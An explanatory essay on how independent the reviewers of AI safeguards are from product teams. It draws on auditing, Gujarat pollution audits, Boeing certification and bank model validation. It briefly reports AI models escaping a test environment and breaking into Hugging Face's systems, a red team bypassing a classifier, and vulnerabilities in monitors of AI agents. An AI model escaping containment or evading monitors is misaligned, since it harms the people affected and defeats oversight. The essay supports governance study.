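# Independence of Safeguard Adequacy Reviews from Product Teams at AI Developers

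## Who judges an AI model's safeguards, and what independence means

Frontier AI companies test new models for dangerous abilities before releasing them, mainly the ability to help with biological weapons, chemical weapons or cyberattacks, and the ability to speed up AI research. When a model has such an ability, the company adds safeguards, meaning measures that lower the risk. It may train the model to refuse certain requests, run a classifier (a separate program that reads the traffic and blocks what looks dangerous), monitor users, or limit who gets access. Somebody must then conduct an adequacy review, judging whether the safeguards are enough for the planned release.

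At every large developer, the people who judge whether a model's safeguards are adequate work for the company, which earns money when they say yes. If they approve inadequate safeguards, the harm falls mostly on others. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for managing these risks, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

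The companies know about the conflict. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concedes that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities" and recommends that third parties ultimately determine whose safety arguments are adequate. For now, Anthropic decides this itself, as do its competitors.

### From capability test to release

The sequence of steps is much the same across the industry. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three developers' policies, found that all three included tests designed to draw out a model's full capabilities and conditions under which the developer would halt deployment because its mitigations fell short. OpenAI has published its individual steps in some detail, though *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that it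 was rewriting them in August 2026.

A hypothetical company wants to start selling a model, Heron, on June 1. Its capability testers start in March, using a version of Heron that almost never refuses requests, because they want to know what a determined attacker could get out of it. At OpenAI, the automated biology tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to its release. A score above a preset level suggests that the model may have reached a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability that triggers a demand for stronger safeguards. If the scores leave doubt, the company can commission slower work, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. The results go into a capabilities report. Everyone at the company is pleased when a tester finds nothing. A delay does the tester little harm, but reporting a dangerous capability gives several colleagues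 weeks of extra work, and they will probably complain.

For biology and chemistry, a model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold if it gives a novice, someone with only a basic technical background, meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Whether a model does this is partly a matter of judgement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, reports that the company has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first of its models to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and therefore needed stronger safeguards.

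In April the safeguard engineers build Heron's classifier, which checks each request and answer and blocks detailed help with dangerous pathogens, except for vetted biologists. Under OpenAI's procedure, staff list the plausible ways the harm could come about and match safeguards to each. They also choose how to measure whether each safeguard works and what score counts as working. In mid-May a red team, whose job is to attack the system, gets past the classifier with a new trick. A proper fix will take six weeks. A delay would give the lead engineer time to do the job well, but everyone would learn that she did not have it ready.

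A safety researcher writes the safeguards report. OpenAI asks for it to cover four things: the routes to harm and the safeguard on each, the evidence that those safeguards work, an assessment of the residual risk (what is left after counting the safeguards), and any notable limits of the information. The researcher depends on the engineers for nearly all the facts, and a delay would mean rewriting the report. She also chooses the words. "A known weakness, fix under way" and "the red team bypassed the classifier in two days" may both be true of Heron, but they would give a reader different impressions.

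The report then goes to the reviewer, who has three options under OpenAI's scheme. He can find the safeguards sufficient and recommend release, ask for more testing, or find them insufficient and propose an alternative, such as stronger safeguards or different conditions of release. Heron's reviewer might suggest selling only to vetted customers until the fix is in place. If he recommends waiting, he can almost never prove afterwards that it prevented anything, though his name will be on the review if he recommends release and the trick spreads.

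The chief executive decides whether to accept the residual risk. OpenAI adds a written justification to this step, including the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. Six weeks is a long delay for her. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 figure of roughly 110 days between major model releases, so the fix would take up more than a third of that interval. But she also avoids a disaster that she would have to answer for. The head of the launch, who promised customers a release on the first of June, has the most to lose from a delay and the least to gain.

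Reviews do not always coincide with releases. Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports, which assess the risks of its models and the strength of its mitigations, every three to six months rather than with each model. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than those already analysed.

### Four roles

A sentence such as "the safety team approved the model" can refer to four different jobs. The builder makes the safeguard. The author turns the evidence about it into a written argument. The reviewer looks for flaws in the argument and judges whether the remaining risk is small enough. The decider chooses whether to release the model and is accountable for the result.

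Combining some roles does little harm. Someone who builds a classifier and also writes the report on it will judge it too generously, but she knows it better than anyone, and a good reviewer can correct for her bias. Letting an author review her own report is more harmful, because the paperwork looks complete even though no review has happened.

Combining the roles of reviewer and decision-maker is harder to assess. A reviewer who also decides can enforce an objection, but that person has revenue in mind while judging the risk, and nobody reading the file later can separate the two considerations. Anthropic leans towards this arrangement. Its subject experts draft the Risk Report and other staff criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy, then determine both whether the assessment is adequate and what follows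 for deployment. OpenAI separates the roles by having an internal Safety Advisory Group make recommendations to its leadership, which decides.

Judging whether safeguards are adequate involves two questions. The first is how often an attacker will get past Heron's classifier. This is a question of evidence, and the reviewer should know more about it than the chief executive does. The second is what failure rate is too high, which testing can't answer. Two honest people can agree on the failure rate and disagree about the release, so a dissent is much more useful when the dissenter says which question it concerns.

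It also helps to know who made a safeguard decision. In early August 2026, OpenAI slowed down its next model because of its cyber capabilities. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the company had not said who made that decision. It may well have been the right one, but outsiders could not tell whether a reviewer had required it or an executive had happened to be cautious.

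### The three lines model

Other industries have a standard way of dividing this work, called the three lines model. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) summarises the version that the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's global body, issued in July 2026. The first line runs the operation and owns its risks. The second consists of specialists who advise, monitor and challenge the first, with enough separation to notice what it misses. The third is internal audit, which gives the board independent assurance about how the organisation governs and controls its risks, and may not take management decisions. Heron's safeguard engineer belongs to the first line, as does the report's author, unless a risk department employs her. The chief executive heads the first line, as the manager who accepts the risk. The reviewer belongs to the second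 line. Bank supervisors call that line's work "effective challenge" when the reviewers have the expertise, independence and standing to force changes.

Nobody in Heron's story belongs to the third line, internal audit. An internal auditor would check whether the reviewer had the evidence he needed and whether the company followed its own rules, then report to the board. She would not judge whether Heron is safe enough to sell. In late 2025, Gomez and colleagues saw little evidence that assurance at frontier developers extended to governance or to compliance with the developers' own safety frameworks. Anthropic does commit to commissioning an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but the review covers only procedure.

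### Independent of whom, and in whose eyes

The second line has some distance from the first, but the same employer pays both, so calling the second line "independent" is problematic.

Independence from the product team means that the reviewer's pay, prospects and standing do not depend on the model being released on time. Independence from the company means that they do not depend on the company's fortunes at all. A reviewer can be outside the company and still depend on the product team. If Heron's launch team hires an outside consultancy to review the classifier, pays it from the launch budget and hints at more work, the consultancy has a financial reason to please the launch team. An internal auditor who answers to the board works for the company but does not depend on the launch team. If the product team includes everyone whose goals or standing depend on the release, the chief executive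 is arguably a member, so a reviewer who reports to her is independent of the launch manager but still answers to someone with an interest in the launch.

A reviewer is independent in fact if they would reach and report an unwelcome conclusion when the evidence called for one, and independent in appearance if outsiders have reason to believe this. Gomez and colleagues point out that an in-house audit team can have strong structural independence and still strike outsiders as "marking one's own homework", while an outside firm looks independent but may have a conflict of interest if it also sells the company consultancy or tools. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that companies may describe an internal audit function as independent when it has only some operational independence from the product teams, so the label alone is weak evidence.

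Nobody can look inside a reviewer's head, so outsiders have to go by arrangements they can check.

### Six tests of independence

Six questions cover most of what matters about a reviewer's position. Anthropic's rules for outside review of its Risk Reports clearly pass on several of them, at least on paper. The company calls this kind of review an experiment and requires it only in certain circumstances.

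One test of independence is who appoints and removes the reviewer. Anthropic's arrangement passes because the company consults its board on the choice of outside reviewers and needs the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from management. If Heron's launch head picks the reviewer from a list and redraws the list every spring, the arrangement fails even if he has never removed anyone from it, because the reviewer knows that he could.

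One test of independence is whom the reviewer reports to. An internal auditor who reports directly to the board passes, but a reviewer managed by the vice president who promised the release date does not, because the chief executive will see the reviewer's objection only as a brief mention in that vice president's summary.

One test of independence is whether the reviewer has a financial interest in the developer. Under Anthropic's rules, the reviewing organisation, the people doing the review, and everyone above them in its hierarchy must have no financial interest in Anthropic. An employee whose bonus depends on Heron shipping this quarter clearly fails this test. Shares make the test awkward in practice. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that auditors should have no direct financial stake in the companies they assess, but also observes that many experts on frontier AI hold equity in frontier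 AI companies. A strict rule therefore excludes many of the people best able to understand the evidence.

The value of a review depends partly on what evidence and how much time the reviewer gets. Anthropic promises that its outside reviewers will collectively see every section of the report, with redactions only where the law prohibits disclosure or where Anthropic needs to protect its legal rights, and asks for their comments within 30 days. Outside investigators had poor access to evidence after a 2026 incident at OpenAI. That summer, the company's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the investigators could not query the model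 involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The investigation concerned an incident rather than a release, but an adequacy review under the same conditions would be worth very little.

One test of a reviewer's independence is what the reviewer can block. A reviewer clearly passes if a release requires their signature and only the board, in writing, can overrule them. OpenAI's arrangement fails this test because its leadership can decide without the Safety Advisory Group taking part at all, though it does leave one identifiable person responsible for the decision. A reviewer could also have an intermediate power, such as the right to demand another round of testing, which may amount to a veto if the launch date is close enough.

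*Who learns that the reviewer disagreed?* Anthropic asks its outside reviewers to publish a report that covers any disagreement with its key claims, and restricts only their disclosure of confidential information. Heron's company fails this test if the dissent stays in a folder that the launch team controls and the public hears only that a review took place.

A weak answer to one question can undo a strong answer to another, so the answers can't simply be added up. For example, a reviewer who has a veto but only one weekend to read the file will sign off. The questions about who can remove the reviewer and what evidence the reviewer sees probably deserve the most weight, because the other protections matter only if the reviewer objects. A reviewer without the evidence will not know there is anything to object to, and one whom the launch head can replace may see a problem and keep quiet.

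### The case for staying close

All six tests favor reviewers who are distant from the launch, but Gomez and colleagues warn that outside audit teams lack deep knowledge of a developer's systems and safety culture, which limits their ability to tell whether a control works in practice or only on paper. Suppose Heron's classifier silently skipped a tenth of all traffic last week. An engineer working nearby would have heard about it from colleagues, while a reviewer with no conflicts of interest would be reading a report finished before the failure.

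Reviewers who are distant from the product team also tend to find problems late. They receive a complete document after the launch date is set, so any change they ask for delays the launch. A reviewer who sat in on the design meetings could have raised the same point earlier, when the change would have taken an afternoon.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety. Neither disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biology and cyber. The Next Web gives the arguments for and against this arrangement. Colleagues can file warnings with a central risk team and then forget them, while specialists inside the engineering teams can act on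 what they see. But without a central team, no single team has the whole picture, and the people who must call a halt work among those shipping the product.

Reviewers who work closely with a product team know its safeguards well but have less reason to judge them impartially. A reviewer who advised on safeguards in April is partly judging his own advice when he reviews them in May. Gomez and colleagues raise the same worry about auditors who check controls they recently helped to design, and suggest cooling-off periods as a remedy. These help, but they keep the best-informed person away from the review for a while.

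The limited evidence suggests that reviewers working inside a company catch different things from those working at a distance. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside reviewers found important gaps in a Google DeepMind safety case, a written argument that a model lacked the ability to scheme against its developers. The reviewers attributed these gaps more to the state of the field than to the company. They could work from a distance because a written argument is easier to review on paper than a running system. Charnock and colleagues describe how a METR staff member spent three weeks inside Anthropic in March 2026, attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. These are only two cases, and nobody had the same reviewer examine the same system from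 both positions.

The METR visit also shows that an outsider can review safeguards from inside a developer without depending on the head of a launch for promotion. Such an embedded evaluator has access close to an employee's and can hear informal conversations among staff, but the developer decides how much access to give. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access in 2026, but by November the pilot programme appeared to be much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

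## How an interest in the release can bias a review

A reviewer who wants a release to go ahead may call the safeguards adequate while knowing they are too weak, or may come to believe they are adequate because he hopes so. The public gets the same unsafe model either way. The threat of punishment may deter a reviewer from lying, but it will do little to prevent a sincere mistake.

The best evidence on how a reviewer's interest in the outcome can bias a review comes from accounting, pollution control and aviation, where outsiders could compare what a reviewer reported with what was true. Applying this evidence to AI requires some care.

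### Where the bias gets in

The results for Heron's classifier depend on which tests the safeguard team runs. The team might send it ten thousand dangerous biology questions, all in English and each in a single message, and find that it blocks 99% of them. A patient attacker would split his question over twenty messages or ask it in Burmese. If the team tried neither, a reviewer who checks the numbers in the safeguards report will find them all correct. Noticing that tests are missing is much harder, particularly for a reviewer who wants Heron released.

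Someone also has to decide when to stop testing. Suppose Heron passes if no more than 5% of the red team's attacks succeed. In the first round, 7% succeed. The engineers suspect a fault in the test, correct it, try again and get 6%. They correct another fault, get 4% and write the report. Both faults may well have been real, but if the first round had come out at 4%, nobody would have looked for faults, including any that made Heron look safer than it was. Banks face the same temptation when they test their own risk models.

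An interest in the release can also affect how a reviewer judges ambiguous evidence. Suppose the red team makes 1,000 attempts. In 30 of them, Heron plainly gives dangerous help. In another 40, its answer is partly wrong or already in a textbook, and the company's biologists disagree about whether it would help anyone. If the reviewer counts none of the 40, the failure rate is 3% and Heron passes. If he counts them all, it is 7% and Heron fails. A reviewer who hopes for a pass can reach one without ignoring any evidence, by finding the less worried biologists slightly more convincing in each of the 40 cases.

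A deadline can cut the review short. Suppose Heron's reviewer receives the safeguards report five days before the launch but needs two weeks to read it properly. He will probably drop the slow tests first, though they are meant to settle what the quick tests left in doubt. In practice he needs a definite reason to delay a scheduled launch, even if he could in principle refuse to sign because he ran out of time. A five-day review is unlikely to give him that reason.

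Fear of losing their job mostly affects what reviewers write down. A reviewer who has concluded that the classifier isn't good enough may still write "adequate, with minor reservations", even if nobody has threatened him, because he remembers what happened to the last person who delayed a launch. The same fear can stop an engineer from informally telling the reviewer about a bypass, so the reviewer doesn't know about it when he writes the review.

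Equity gives him a stake in the release even if nobody can dismiss him. If he holds $2 million of the company's shares and a six-week delay would take 3% off their value, his objection would cost him $60,000. Equity also makes him a little more careful, because the shares would fall if Heron caused a disaster. But he can't lose more than the shares are worth, however many people are hurt, and the delay is sure to cost him money, while the disaster may never happen.

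Deadlines, fear and equity put pressure on a review, which can bias the choice of tests, the decision to stop testing and the interpretation of doubtful results. A company can remove one of these pressures from the reviewer without removing the bias. For example, a reviewer who gives up his shares still lacks the results of any test that the safeguard team, who kept theirs, never ran.

### Dishonesty and honest error

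*Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) argued that the main problem in auditing was unconscious bias, not fraud. Bookkeeping leaves a lot to judgement, and accounting firms are close to their clients, so even an honest and meticulous auditor can unintentionally distort the figures. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) gave an account of this called "moral seduction", in which professionals often fail to notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

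Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether auditors' judgments depend on whom they work for. In five invented cases where the accounting rules gave no clear answer, 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms judged whether a company's accounts complied with the rules. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and the other half read that they were working for an outside investor considering an investment in the company. The company's auditors approved its accounts 29% of the time, and the investor's auditors 21% of the time.

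The difference of eight percentage points is not huge, but it appeared even though the auditors never met a client, earned nothing from their answers and did not have to justify them. They also had unusual reasons to be strict. All of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed was headed "Auditor independence and bias". The difference might be larger with a real client and fee. However, when the researchers asked the auditors to value the disputed items themselves, the company's auditors were only slightly more generous, and that difference was not statistically significant.

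The experiment can't show whether the auditors believed their own answers. A second experiment, with 112 paid volunteers, was better designed to test this. Each group had a buyer, a seller and an agent for each of them. All four read the same file on a company for sale, and the agents advised their clients on the price. Then the researchers asked each agent for a valuation that the client would never see. They told the agents to be as impartial as possible, and offered a bonus to any who came within $3 million of the figure set by a panel of finance and accounting professors.

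The professors had valued the company at $14 million. The sellers' agents valued it at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. By this stage an agent had nothing to gain from exaggerating and could lose the bonus by doing so. If the agents had been slanting their public advice on purpose, they should have stopped here, but their estimates still favored their own side.

The agents knew that their role had influenced them, but they underestimated how much. Those working for sellers thought it had raised their valuations by about $0.9 million, but on average their valuations exceeded the professors' by more than three times that amount. In a third experiment, 57% of the agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, and 25% of them were. Reviewers are therefore worth asking whether they feel biased, but they will probably underestimate their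 bias.

The type of pay had no detectable effect on the agents' private valuations. Some agents received a flat fee, some a payment that depended on the sale price, and some could earn future business from their client. Even the valuations of agents on a flat fee favoured their own side. Moore and colleagues concluded that working for someone with a known preference biased the agents more than money did. They may be right, but each experiment had only 56 agents spread over six conditions, so it could easily have failed to detect a moderate effect of pay.

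If the same thing happens at AI companies, ending the launch bonus will not be enough to make Heron's reviewer impartial, because he will still know what his employer would like to hear. There are reasons to expect a smaller effect, though. A volunteer who overvalues an imaginary company loses three dollars, whereas someone who reviews safeguards against biological weapons knows that people may die if he is wrong. Some safety researchers may even be biased against a release, if they took the job in order to stop dangerous ones. The experiments suggest that people drift towards the side they work for, but a safety researcher may not think of the launch team as his side.

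### A worked illustration

A small model helps to show how much these faults could matter. The numbers are invented for illustration and describe no real company.

Let t be the highest acceptable level of risk. A reviewer approves a release if he estimates its risk at t or less. Heron's true risk is 1.2t, so the reviewer should reject it. But his estimate differs from the true risk by a random error, which is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3t.

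An unbiased reviewer approves Heron only when the error is −0.2t or lower, which is two-thirds of a standard deviation below zero. This wrong decision happens about 25% of the time. A reviewer who shades by 0.3t subtracts that amount from his estimate before comparing it with t, so he approves Heron whenever the error is +0.1t or lower, which happens about 63% of the time.

Another reviewer collects three independent estimates and keeps the lowest, without altering any of them. The chance that all three come out above t is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%, so he approves Heron the other 58% of the time. He would approve it just as often if he tested up to three times and stopped at the first pass. He does almost as much harm as the reviewer who shades, yet he could truthfully say he reported a real result. If he had averaged the three estimates, the standard deviation of his error would have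 fallen to about 0.17t, and he would have approved Heron only 12% of the time.

Rushing a review does harm even if the reviewer is unbiased. A reviewer who gathers a quarter of the evidence has twice the error and approves Heron 37% of the time.

The usual remedy is to require a second reviewer's approval as well. Suppose the first reviewer shades by 0.3t and the second is unbiased. If the second gathers independent evidence, both approve Heron 16% of the time (63% of 25%). If the second relies on the first reviewer's evidence, both approve it 25% of the time, because the second corrects the first's generous reading of the estimate but not an estimate that is too low by chance.

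The table adds a safe model, with a true risk of 0.8t, that the reviewers ought to approve.

| Who reviews | Approves the unsafe model (1.2t) | Approves the safe model (0.8t) |
|---|---|---|
| One unbiased reviewer | 25% | 75% |
| One unbiased reviewer with a quarter of the evidence | 37% | 63% |
| One reviewer who shades by 0.3t | 63% | 95% |
| One reviewer who keeps the best of three estimates | 58% | 98% |
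| One reviewer who averages three estimates | 12% | 88% |
| The shading reviewer, then an unbiased one with the same evidence | 25% | 75% |
| The shading reviewer, then an unbiased one with independent evidence | 16% | 71% |

Adding an independent second reviewer makes the company hold back many more safe models. A safe model passes the shading reviewer 95% of the time, but passes both reviewers only 71% of the time. Whether the second reviewer is worth adding depends on how common unsafe models are and how bad each mistake is. If nine models in ten are safe, then out of every hundred models she stops about five unsafe releases and holds up about 22 safe ones. She is worth adding if a wrongful release is more than four or five times as bad as a wrongful delay. A wrongful release seems easily that bad when the safeguards are meant to prevent mass-casualty weapons, but probably isn't when the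 risk is that a model writes slightly rude emails.

Averaging more tests stops more unsafe models and passes more safe ones than adding a reviewer does. So a company that wants fewer delays has good reason to give its reviewer more time and evidence, provided the reviewer uses all of it.

A second reviewer helps much less if the evidence is already biased. Suppose the safeguard team runs three tests and gives the reviewer only the best result. An honest reviewer who relies on that result will approve Heron 58% of the time. Adding more honest reviewers who read the same file would not change that rate. Correcting the bias requires someone to see the other two results or run new tests.

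The model leaves out a lot. Nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe to within 30%, and nobody in a real company knows the size of the bias. If the company knew that its reviewer always understated the risk by 0.3t, it could correct for this by lowering the reviewer's threshold to 0.7t.

### Paying auditors to tell the truth: the Gujarat trial

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Researchers worked with the environmental regulator to change who hired and paid the auditors of industrial plants, and then measured the plants' pollution, which is easier to measure than bias.

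Gujarat requires many polluting plants to submit an audit every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who cheated, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, though a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

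The researchers sent independent engineers to measure the same pollutants at the same places. The auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors had also put 73% of the plants in a narrow band just under the limit, where the engineers found only 19%. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

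The researchers changed the arrangement for about half of the 473 plants, chosen at random. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees that covered the cost of the work. Engineers from independent colleges re-measured a random fifth of the readings during unannounced visits, called back-checks. In the second year, the researchers also tied the auditors' pay to their accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

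False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Several audit firms worked under both the old and new arrangements at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The plants then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with nearly all of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for gross violations, so the worst polluters had the most to fear from an honest audit.

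The experiment can't show which part of the remedy caused the improvement, because random assignment, central payment and back-checks all began together. The pollution that auditors reported jumped when the accuracy bonus was added a year later, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. This evidence is weaker, though, because the researchers did not randomise the timing. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee without doing accurate work, or hand some of it back to the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. An AI company that copied only one of the four parts should not expect even a fifth of the benefit.

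Incentives changed what auditors reported in Gujarat, but pay made no detectable difference in the experiments on agents. The most likely explanation is that the Gujarat auditors knew they were reporting falsely. Someone who writes down a reading he never took can stop once honest reporting earns him more. Incentives may help less when a reviewer sincerely misreads an ambiguous result, although a back-check could at least show him that he keeps erring in the same direction.

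Back-checks should carry over to AI quite well where there is something to measure. If Heron's safeguard team reports that its classifier stops 96% of attacks, a second team can attack a random sample of the same categories and see whether it gets a similar figure. No second team can measure the chance that Heron will help somebody build a weapon next year. So back-checks can help keep the reported evidence accurate, but they can't settle whether the residual risk is acceptable.

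Random assignment would be harder to copy. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms that could do roughly the same job, and an auditor needed about three days a year at each plant. Few people can assess a frontier model's safeguards, and they need a long time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know a client is expensive. The central pool may be the easiest part to copy, since it needs only money and someone other than the developer to hand it out, and it applies directly to how outside evaluators are paid.

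The Gujarat auditors worked for separate firms, whereas most adequacy reviewers are employees. Credit ratings offer a closer parallel. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams at one rating agency and found that the internal surveillance team judged a type of complex debt more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated it. The gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Some distance from the business can apparently improve judgement even inside a company. The original ratings did not improve, however, because the surveillance team didn't set them.

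### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

Boeing is the closest parallel to an AI company's reviewer, because it employed the people who checked its aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, must certify a new aircraft design before anyone can sell it. The law lets the FAA delegate much of this work to the manufacturer's employees, who inspect or test parts of the aircraft and judge whether they meet the FAA's standards. The FAA is then supposed to review the riskier parts of that work and issue the certificate. These employees act for the FAA, but the manufacturer pays them and directs the rest of their work.

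In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people. The fullest account of the certification is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation. At first the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, the FAA had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff, and Boeing had about 1,500 certifiers.

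The FAA had also changed whom the certifiers answered to. It used to appoint them individually, and each had a regular contact at the agency. Under a programme it created in 2005, it gave the authority to Boeing, which then appointed and managed the certifiers. They now dealt with the FAA's engineers through Boeing managers. This spared the FAA many enquiries, but a former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that certifiers used to know they would lose their livelihoods if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that this check no longer existed.

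Boeing surveyed its certifiers in November 2016, during the busiest period of work on the MAX, and more than 520 took part. Of those who answered, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure, and four-fifths of that group had experienced it more than once. Twenty-nine percent of respondents were worried about the consequences of reporting such pressure. Respondents mentioned heavy workloads, the schedule, and the confusion of being both a certifier and one of Boeing's own experts. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, instead told Congress that 97% understood the process for reporting pressure, but many of those who understood it were still worried about using it.

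About two-thirds of the certifiers did not take part in the survey, and those who had felt pressure may have been more eager to answer than the rest, or more nervous about answering. The survey also did not measure whether anyone gave in to the pressure.

Most of the committee's examples of how bad news was handled concern MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots, and that relied on a single sensor. In a flight simulator, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS switched on unexpectedly, and called the result "catastrophic". Several certifiers knew about this, and none of them told the FAA. In 2016 another certifier asked what would happen if MCAS switched on repeatedly, because a test pilot had struggled with it. His colleagues decided that it broke no real requirement and made some minor adjustments, and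 the FAA didn't hear about that either.

The other two cases were about what Boeing disclosed. In 2013 a certifier approved a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, after Boeing staff worried that calling it a "new function" might mean more certification work and pilot training. In 2017 a certifier did not tell the FAA that a cockpit alert was not working on most of the MAX fleet, although the approved design required it to work.

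The committee's evidence doesn't suggest that the certifiers were cowardly or corrupt. Some of them raised concerns inside Boeing, and their colleagues explained the concerns away. In most of these cases, no rule required the certifiers to tell the FAA. A draft review by FAA staff from early 2019 found that Boeing's handling of MCAS had complied with the regulations. The committee argues that the FAA might have made the aircraft safer if it had known more. That is plausible, but the committee was judging with hindsight, and the FAA had its own failings.

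There is also a serious case for delegation, because employees can check their employer's product for years without disaster. In 2018, four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft, and US airlines had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018. But aircraft makers had detailed standards and decades of accident investigations to learn from. Reviewers at an AI company have much less to go on, so they must rely more on their own judgement, and the experiments on auditors found bias in such judgements.

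Congress responded with the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act*, which became law in December 2020. According to Business Traveler USA's *Congress Passes FAA Management Reform*, the act requires the FAA to approve each certifier directly and to appoint safety advisers who stay in touch with them throughout the process. The U.S. Code's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members* (2020) now makes it unlawful for a supervisor at a manufacturer of large aircraft to interfere with a certifier's work, with civil penalties. Its definition of interference covers threats and harassment, as well as other duties that conflict with the certifier's work. The second part matters because a manager can bias a certifier without threats, by also making them responsible for the schedule.

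The law required an expert panel to examine manufacturers' certification units. The panel held more than 250 interviews, and the FAA published its findings in 2024. Despite the law, Boeing employees, including certifiers, doubted that they could report safety problems without retaliation. Boeing had by then reorganised the unit's management, which the panel thought had reduced the opportunities for interference. But managers could still retaliate through a certifier's salary, or through the ranking that decides who is furloughed first, according to the summary in Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024). An AI company that wants to protect its reviewers should therefore look at who sets their pay and ranks them, as well as who can fire them.

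Since then the FAA has handed some of the work back to Boeing. It had stopped the company from issuing airworthiness certificates, which confirm that an individual aircraft is safe to operate, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue them again for some aircraft, with Boeing and the FAA taking alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). After eight months, the FAA (2026) reported that production quality was comparable in both sets of weeks, and it returned the whole task to Boeing from 20 July 2026. The decision covers newly built aircraft and does not mean that Boeing is certifying the designs again (Airways, 2026).

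Alternating weeks was a clever way to compare an interested checker with a disinterested one. The result is reassuring about routine work that the FAA was watching, but it is weaker evidence of what a Boeing certifier would do on finding a fault that could ground the fleet. Checking a finished aircraft against an approved design is also a narrower job than deciding whether the design is safe. The AI equivalent of that narrower job would be checking that Heron's classifier is running as the safeguards report describes, and a developer could alternate its own staff with outsiders to do it. An adequacy review is more like certifying the design, and a developer releases too few major models for anyone to learn much from alternating reviewers.

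Unlike Heron's reviewer, Boeing's certifiers formally represented a public regulator, which could refuse the certificate if they told it what they knew. When his colleagues explain away his objection, Heron's reviewer can take it only to others in the company.

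## How banks separate model validation from model builders

Banks also rely on employees to check their colleagues' work, and bank regulators have set out in detail what makes such checks useful. In banking, a model is a quantitative method that turns data into an estimate, such as how many borrowers will default next year or how much a trading desk could lose on a bad day. Most of these models are far simpler than Heron, but they also have builders and people waiting to use them, and the bank must first judge whether they are good enough.

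A bank gains financially from a low estimate of risk. Regulators require banks to hold capital, which is shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors suffer, and let some large banks calculate the required amount with their own models. Suppose a bank has lent $10 billion to small businesses and must hold capital worth 8% of that, or $800 million. If a new model produces a lower risk estimate and the requirement falls to 6%, the bank frees $200 million for more lending or dividends, and the lending department has reason to favor the people who built the model.

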